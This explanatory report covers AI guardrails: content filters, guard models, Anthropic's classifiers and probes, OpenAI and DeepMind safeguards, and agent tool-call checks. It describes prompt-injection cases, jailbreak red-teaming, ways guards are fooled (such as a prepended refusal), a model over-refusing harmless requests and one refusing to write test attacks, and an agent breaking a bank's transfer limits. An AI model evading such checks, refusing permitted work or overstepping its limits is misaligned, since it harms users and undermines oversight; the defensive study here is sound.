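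Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects also remain wherever the model runs. If the furniture retailer never sets up a filter, its assistant will still usually decline to write the bank scam. So will an open-weight model running on a laptop without a platform. But the laptop's owner can retrain the model, so the protection works mainly against people who don't make that effort.

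## What guardrails check in text going in and coming out

A filter can enforce rules that the developer never trained into the model. For example, a bank may not want its support assistant to give investment advice, which a general-purpose model will often offer. Other filters check for the harms that safety training also covers, and some check only for factual mistakes. Vendors sell all of these as guardrails, so a bank that has turned on six may have only one or two that would hinder a fraudster.

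### The usual checks

| Check | Example at a bank | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A customer asks for help threatening a neighbour | Misuse |
| Attempts to override instructions | A message tells the assistant to drop the bank's rules | Misuse, or prompt injection if the text comes from a document |
| Personal data and secrets | A reply includes another customer's account number | Privacy |
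| Forbidden topics | A customer asks whether to buy gold | Company policy |
| Unsupported claims | A reply gives the wrong monthly fee | Quality |
| Unsafe code or links | A reply links to a fake login page | Security |

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct as harmful content. The operator sets how strictly to filter each. Microsoft's filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The operator chooses the lowest severity at which the filter acts. The settings are easy to misread because Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive", even though it flags the most text, acting on anything of low severity or above. These filters cover everyday harms, and the large developers build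 separate classifiers for help with weapons and hacking.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks text for attempts to override instructions, both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Microsoft's example is a document containing an order to announce a security breach on the company's blog. The check returns two true-or-false values, which show whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. An optional feature called spotlighting rewrites the document in base-64, a standard encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model gives the contents less weight than the user's request. The encoded text is longer and costs more to process, and the model's output occasionally mentions the encoding when the user hasn't asked about it.

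Filters for personally identifiable information (PII) look for names, addresses, card numbers, passwords and access keys. The filter described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* can block the whole text or replace each item with a label such as {EMAIL}. Operators can choose different actions for users' messages and the assistant's replies. This is useful because a customer may have good reason to type their own account number, but the assistant should never print someone else's. NVIDIA also offers this check for retrieved documents, so it can remove another customer's details before the model reads them.

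To block a topic, the operator writes a short definition of it and can add a few sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The operator can't define a topic by exception, as in "everything except banking." A separate word filter blocks exact words or phrases, such as a competitor's name.

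Checks for unsupported claims compare the reply with the documents the application retrieved. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that gives each reply a grounding score for whether the source supports it and a relevance score for whether it answers the question. In one example, the source lists a $10 monthly fee for a checking account and no charge for domestic transfers. A reply that put the monthly fee at $5 should get a low grounding score. A reply that domestic transfers are free is correct, but it should get a low relevance score if the customer asked about the monthly fee. A high grounding score means only that the reply agrees with the source, which may be out of date.

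LlamaFirewall, a toolkit that Meta uses, scans an agent's output for insecure code, according to Toyoda and colleagues. AWS can check code for harmful content in places such as comments and variable names. An operator can also set AWS's personal-data filter to mask every web address, which would remove the link to the fake login page from a reply, along with any link to the bank's real one.

### Four ways to build a check

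The simplest check is a fixed rule. A program checks whether the text contains a listed word or matches a pattern, such as 11 digits in a row. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a guardrail that compares each user's message with a single pattern. Fixed rules usually take well under a millisecond, and anyone can see why they blocked something. They suit items with a fixed form, such as card numbers, but they can't judge meaning. A rule against the word "gold" would block questions about the bank's gold credit card and miss a question about buying bullion.

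Matching by similarity copes better with rewording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator stores the vectors of sample messages that the assistant should accept or reject, and the program compares each new message with them. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

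cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The program returns the label of the closest example and its score, and the guardrail acts if the score passes a threshold. This often takes a few milliseconds. The method fails when a message resembles none of the stored examples. It can also confuse messages that share a subject but not a purpose, such as a question about reporting a scam text and a request to write one.

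Developers train a classifier on many labelled texts, and it then gives each new text a label or a score. Microsoft's harm filters work this way. Small classifiers are about as fast as similarity matching, and larger ones take longer. Classifiers can recognise harmful wording that wasn't in their training examples, but they are less reliable on categories or kinds of text that their training didn't cover. If the bank starts selling mortgages and its own classifier wasn't trained on mortgage questions, somebody has to label new examples and retrain it.

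An operator can avoid that training by giving a general language model a written policy along with the text and asking whether the text complies. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* includes self-checks of this kind, with sample prompts that NVIDIA recommends only as a starting point. These checks are usually slower, taking anywhere from a small fraction of a second to several seconds. The verdict also depends on how well the policy is written, and because the checking model has to read the suspect text, instructions in that text may mislead it too.

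Much of the delay comes from models that write out their reasoning before they decide. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) started with a guard that writes the most plausible harmless reading of a message, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. They trained a new version to make the comparison in its internal activations, without writing it out. The new version was 19.4 times as fast when handling one message at a time, and about as accurate.

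### Uber's comparison

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guardrail for Uber's customer-facing assistants that checks every message and reply against a description of the assistant's job. They rated four designs but did not test fixed rules, which they consider hard to extend across many assistants and often unable to take context into account.

| Design | Accuracy | Performance on new assistants | Complexity of running it |
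|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Classifier trained on the assistants' examples | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Similarity first, then a general model for unclear cases | High | High | High |
| General model with a written policy | High | High | Low |

Similarity matching was rated fastest, and the other three tied. The comparison gives no figures behind the ratings, so the size of the gaps is unknown. Uber chose the general model with a written policy, mainly because one model could serve many assistants with little extra work.

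The assistant can't start on a message until the guardrail has approved it, so Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services could not do this consistently. Of five open-weight models it tested on its own hardware, Uber picked Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. It approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, with a median time of 95 milliseconds. It also approved 15% of a general set of attacks, the highest share of the five. A related model approved 7% of the attacks but took 150 milliseconds, while the smallest model was the quickest but turned away between a third and a half of legitimate requests. Uber accepted more missed attacks in return for wrongly blocking fewer customers, which may suit a ride-booking company better than a bank.

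The written policy can be an allowlist, which describes what the assistant may do, or a blocklist, which describes what it must refuse. Uber has a language model draft the allowlist from the assistant's code and instructions. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them, and the team adds legitimate requests the list missed.

To compare the lists, Pal and colleagues put together 2,180 test messages for four kinds of assistant, including one for banking. The messages included ordinary requests and replies, attacks, and harmless messages that were out of scope, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote many of the messages but refused to write the attacks, so the team produced those from templates.

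| Policy given to the model | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after a review of its mistakes | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist missed most out-of-scope messages because nobody can list everything that a bank's assistant is not for. AWS's denied topics probably have the same weakness, since AWS allows at most 30 and rules out exceptions. An allowlist can also stop some misuse. If a fraudster asks the bank's assistant to write a fake delivery notice, the allowlist can block the request as out of scope even if the guardrail doesn't recognise the fraud.

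Pal and colleagues conclude that a blocklist adds nothing useful to a good allowlist, though using both lists cut the share of attacks and out-of-scope messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%. A bank might accept more false alarms to get that reduction, and Uber itself keeps a central blocklist of known attacks for all its assistants. The test also favours allowlists, because the team used the same allowlist to decide which messages the guardrail ought to block.

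Uber reports that its guardrail has a false positive rate below 1% and a false negative rate below 2% in production. Separate load tests, which left out network delays, gave a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds. The system saves time by reusing its earlier processing of the fixed instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the text the model reads. It rejects text over a length limit without checking it, which affects 2.1% of traffic. If most of that text is legitimate, the length limit blocks more legitimate text than the model's mistakes do. The guardrail judges each message separately and doesn't inspect tool calls, so Pal and colleagues don't claim that it stops attacks spread over a conversation or hidden in documents.

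### Models trained to be guards

An operator can also download a guard model, a language model already trained to judge whether text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early example that labelled both users' messages and assistants' replies. WildGuard, from 2024, could also identify refusals. In 2025, GuardReasoner added written reasoning, and Qwen3Guard covered more languages.

These models were trained mostly on general categories of harm, which don't include, for example, a bank's rule against investment advice. Newer open guards such as DynaGuard and PolicyGuard-4B read the operator's policy along with the text. The operator can change the rules without retraining the guard, as with a general model, but unlike a general model, these guards are trained specifically to judge whether a text breaks a policy.

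A guard's training doesn't always carry over to new kinds of input. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that PolicyGuard-4B did well on a test of policy violations but failed on records of what agents had done. AgentDoG, a guard trained on such records, did best on them but was weaker at applying written policies.

The guards' confidence was also unreliable. When a guard is 90% confident, it should be right about nine times in ten. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. An operator who uses confidence scores to decide which messages a person should review could therefore let harmful ones through without review.

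Pham and colleagues improved the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by training it on more varied data. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a single message, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. On three tests with unfamiliar input, the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 45 points on average. Its size did not change, so much of its earlier failure must have come from narrow training data.

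### Mistaking a refusal for a harmless reply

Training data probably also explain a mistake that researchers reported in August 2026. A guard that checks replies learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Developers often use refusals from safety-trained models as the harmless examples and replies from models without safety training as the harmful ones, so very few examples contain both a refusal and harmful content. A guard can do well on such data by recognising the wording of a refusal, without learning to judge the rest of the reply.

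In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals, or 0.58%, had the label "harmful".

They then added a stock refusal to each of 282 harmful replies from a standard test, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusals on nine guard models from six families, and counted the replies for which at least one refusal changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

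| Guard model | Training data | Replies with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2-8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% |
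| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% |

WildGuard flagged only 67% of the harmful replies before the researchers added a refusal, and still flagged only about 30% whichever refusal they added. Adding sentences that did not express a refusal changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of replies, so extra text alone did not cause the drop.

For the two Nemotron models, those other sentences had nearly as much effect as the refusals. Their training data came from Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe replies, many of which explain a danger or offer an alternative instead of just refusing. That fits the explanation, although the guards differ in other ways too. In each family with two sizes, the smaller model made the mistake more often in this test, so operators who choose a small guard for speed may see more of these errors.

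Feng and colleagues repaired much of the damage without retraining. In seven of the guards, they switched off the internal components most involved in the mistake, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unaltered replies stayed about the same, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals. The repair requires access to the guard's weights, so a bank that rents its guard as an online service would have to wait for the supplier to make it.

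The mistake may matter even when nobody is attacking the guard, because safe completions often decline only part of a request. They can therefore contain both refusal wording and content that still needs checking.

### One message through a bank's checks

Suppose a bank uses AWS's guardrails for its support assistant. The bank has turned on the filters for harmful content and for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, set the personal-data filter to mask account numbers, and made investment advice a denied topic. A logged-in customer writes, "My account number is 40271865530. Why did you charge me $10 this month, and should I move my savings into gold?"

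AWS runs all the input checks at once to save time. The filters for harmful content and override attempts find nothing. The personal-data filter detects the account number, partly from the words in front of it. AWS warns that this filter works less well on very short texts, so it might have missed the number if the customer had sent only the digits. The bank could add a fixed rule for 11-digit numbers as a backup. The topic filter matches the question about gold to the definition of investment advice.

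A match on one denied topic blocks the whole message. The customer gets a reply the bank wrote in advance, perhaps "I can't help with investment advice", and no explanation of the $10. Uber's guardrail would probably have done the same, since it blocked 92.2% of test messages that combined a legitimate request with one it should refuse. If the bank has turned on AWS's logging of model requests, the log contains the full account number, because masking doesn't apply to the logs.

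The bank can change one setting to let the question about the fee through. AWS lets an operator detect a topic in incoming messages without blocking it, and still block it in replies. The application then receives a report that the message touches on investment advice, and can tell the model to answer only the rest.

With this setting, the message reaches the model with {US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER} in place of the digits. The model can't pass the number to a tool, but the application already has the customer's identity from the login. It then retrieves the bank's list of fees and adds it to the model's input. The model drafts a reply stating that the $10 is the monthly fee for a checking account and that it can't advise on buying gold.

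The output checks now run on the draft. They skip any reasoning the model wrote before it, so the bank should not show that reasoning to the customer. The filters for harmful content and personal data find nothing. The topic check is harder, because the draft mentions gold only to decline the question, and a filter that reacted to the word alone would block a good reply. If the topic filter allows the draft, the grounding check compares it with the list of fees and finds the $10 there. If the model had written $5, a low score should have stopped the reply. Here, the customer learns what the charge was for and that the assistant can't advise on gold.

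## How frontier developers build misuse classifiers

The bank's filters detect things like threats and account numbers. They might never flag someone trying to make a nerve agent, because most of that person's questions would look like ordinary chemistry. To catch such requests, developers of the most capable models run separate misuse classifiers on nearly all traffic, with exemptions for some vetted users. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its system, Constitutional Classifiers.

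### The first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It is a different document from the constitution that guides Claude's safety training. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. As in safety training, the harmless examples keep the classifier from blocking too much.

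A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. A second model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating and rephrasing these, had a model write attempted jailbreaks, and added ordinary harmless text from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

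The team used this data to train two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the reply as it streams, one token (a piece of text) at a time. At each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the platform cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. The platform can't undo a cutoff, so later in training the team replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far.

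Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer counted if a grading model found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model that doesn't refuse.

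None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, after an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). One appeared to, but Anthropic traced its success to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

This prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to compare the layers of protection.

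| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (model trained not to refuse) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low for a model with no protection, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, and many of the prompts no longer drew out anything harmful. The sample is a poor measure of what safety training achieves because participants wrote the prompts for a system that already had safety training.

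A later set of classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited to chemical weapons, was cheap enough to run and refused few enough harmless requests to be considered for deployment. The team tested it on automated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. According to Anthropic, the attack success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Chemistry questions were wrongly flagged more often than other traffic. When the team applied the improved method to the broader CBRN list, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of mistaken refusals depends a lot on how much the list forbids.

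Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than an estimated 33. Their answers usually had less detail than those of an unprotected model, though that may be partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it was deploying might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

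### Judging the whole exchange

In the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, the input classifier ran before there was a reply to read, and the output classifier judged every reply without the user's message. A reply such as "yes, but use twice as much of the second one" is impossible to judge without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers.

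They fixed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message first, then keeps checking the message and reply together as the model writes the reply. The existing input classifier did this well without special training once it was also given the reply.

To compare the designs, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, less than half the rate per attempt. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions, taking 27 hours of work on average, while the only attack to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

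The old output classifier was a fairly small model. Having a larger one read every reply raised the cost of the safeguards by half.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *p* of traffic, the average cost is

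*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Suppose the first stage costs 2% as much as a call to the main model and passes 5% of traffic to a second stage that costs 50% as much. The average cost per request is then 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.5% of a main model call, compared with 50% if the second stage ran on all traffic.

The first stage can also raise many false alarms, because a flagged exchange goes to the second stage instead of being refused. But it must miss very few harmful exchanges, since the second stage never checks what the first lets through. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

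Their first cascade used a screening model that needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage model, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If one second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade's average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Screening accounted for 77% of that, so passing on less traffic would have saved little, and the team needed a first stage that used much less compute.

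### Reading the model's activations

As Claude processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The model uses them to work out the next token and then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because Claude has already processed the text, the probe adds very little computation.

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *ψ*ₜ stands for the activations from all layers at token *t*, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant, the score is

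*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

and the estimated probability of harm is

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 4 gives about 98%.

Scores for single tokens are jumpy. One alarming word in a harmless history essay could stop the reply, so the team averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

*s*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

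With this smoothing, the probe raises an alarm only if the evidence of harm lasts for more than a word or so. In deployment, the team replaced this method with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the platform then has to store only one number between tokens.

Training posed a harder problem because each example has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the exchange as a whole is harmful and 0 if it isn't. But many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Suppose two conversations open with the same homework question about acids, and only one goes on to weapons. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards giving the homework question a 50% probability of harm.

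The team's solution was to give the tokens unequal weight:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, σ(*s*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/τ) / Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ/τ)

Here *L* is the loss, the total error that training tries to reduce. ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability (binary cross-entropy), which is small when the estimate is near the label and grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the team set it to 1. If three points in a harmful conversation have smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%, so the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weights put nearly all the penalty on the worst false alarm, which suits a system in which one false alarm ends the reply.

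Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting or using fewer layers each made the probe worse. The best version missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges, all by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. When each classifier was adjusted to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the probe beat the small screening model from the first cascade and almost matched the second-stage classifier. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

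Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

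Combining two classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they always miss the same exchanges, 10% still do.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. Two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with an external classifier. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The external classifiers read the text, whereas the probe uses the main model's internal processing of it.

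Agreement in ranking is only indirect evidence about errors, but the results of combining classifiers support the same conclusion. Averaging the scores of the probe and the external classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also stopped more than averaging two external classifiers, which required more compute and did only modestly better than either of the two alone. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and external classifier.

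In the finished system, the probe screens everything, and a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 checks what it sends on. The final score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 4 and the external classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 1.75, which means a probability of harm of about 85%. The external classifier alone would have put it at 27%. Likewise, a low enough score from the external classifier can clear a harmless chemistry question that the probe flagged.

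Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. Google DeepMind's results, discussed below, suggest this isn't always true.

### What the second version achieved

Anthropic ran the finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system needed only about 5.5% of the compute it would take to run the second stage on all traffic, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

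| Design | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the classifiers need much less computation. Anthropic puts their total at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7% in the first paper.

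The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the team's own updated version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The cascade without a probe refused less traffic than the finished system did.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to beat. The evidence for judging whole exchanges is better. The three designs that do so had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic replaced half the questions and raised the rewards partway through.

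No participant found a universal jailbreak for the finished system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the paid programme had not found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI also runs a quick check before a more careful one. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that tests whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about safety assigns the reply to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI's first stage detects topics, whereas Anthropic's detects signs of harm, so a biology student's harmless homework should reach OpenAI's second stage quite often. This makes the second stage's accuracy more important and probably increases its share of the compute.

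OpenAI has used probes, which it calls activation classifiers, since GPT-5.6. In higher-risk uses, they can pause a reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then either continues or ends. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each one, whereas a developer can use the same text classifier with several models.

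OpenAI also tries to make Astra's errors independent of the classifiers' errors. It keeps the training that teaches Astra to respond safely to dangerous biology requests separate from the training of the classifiers, to "decorrelate our safeguards". If both were trained on the same examples, a request that fooled the model might be more likely to fool the classifier too. The card includes no measurement of how well this works.

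The card is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI leaves out details that could help attackers. It does include a test that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, ran on Astra and its safeguards together.

| Model with its safeguards | Refused, of requests it should refuse | Allowed, of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

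Astra was better protected but turned away nearly five times the share of harmless requests. The test counts both the model's own refusals and classifier blocks, so it can't show which caused the change. It also used questions from a specialised field, and the rate for ordinary traffic would be lower. Before the release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

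### What Google DeepMind discloses

Google (2026) lists safety filters among the protections it places outside its models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* reports describe which severe risks it tests for. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. The best source on the engineering is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings shaped the probes Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

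The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt will miss one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Training on such long prompts would have cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify the same requests.

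| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks missed, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks missed, very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks missed, several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks missed, written by an AI to evade detection | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

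The new design solved the problem of length but helped much less with attacks written to evade detection. The probe missed twice as many of these attacks as the language model did. Anthropic's claim that probes are harder to fool doesn't hold here, though it may hold for its own models and for weapons questions. Cybersecurity is also harder for any classifier, because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

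Google DeepMind's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model, Flash, decides the cases in between. Flash checked only about 8% of requests. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a cascade can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

### Can a probe work alone?

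Developers usually add a second stage to a probe because probes have been less accurate than language models that read the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that may not need one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score at each token can reflect what came before.

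They also used a language model to divide each training conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations, and to label each part harmful or safe where the policy gave a clear answer. The probe could then learn that a refusal following a harmful request is safe. Anthropic's weighted loss deals with the same problem when the whole exchange has only one label.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful parts, while a text monitor built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra processor reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

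False alarms are the main obstacle to using Reflection AI's probe alone. The team set the threshold to flag up to 5% of harmless examples. Those examples were deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower, but Anthropic's finished system refused just 0.05% of its traffic. Raising the threshold enough to come close to that would make the probe catch fewer attacks, and the paper's main results don't show how many fewer.

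## How guardrails check what an agent does

Misuse classifiers and probes check what a model writes, but an agent can do harm even when everything it tells the user is harmless. Suppose a clerk at the furniture retailer asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and a stranger has sent a message instructing the assistant to forward this month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it sends the invoices with a tool call, then writes an accurate and polite summary. An output filter that checks only the summary will let it through.

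Showing the tool call to the same filter may not help. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict on that command depends on the surrounding text, although the deletion is irreversible in any context. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested existing guard models on agents and found that some were promising at detecting prompt injection but left critical gaps in protecting tool calls.

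Every tool result is also new input. The clerk typed one sentence, but the assistant may then read 40 emails from 40 senders, which a check on the clerk's sentence does not cover.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open-weight models the same money transfer requests with and without working tools. A simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. The requests were ordinary, with no attacker. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 82% of requests that needed some arithmetic first.

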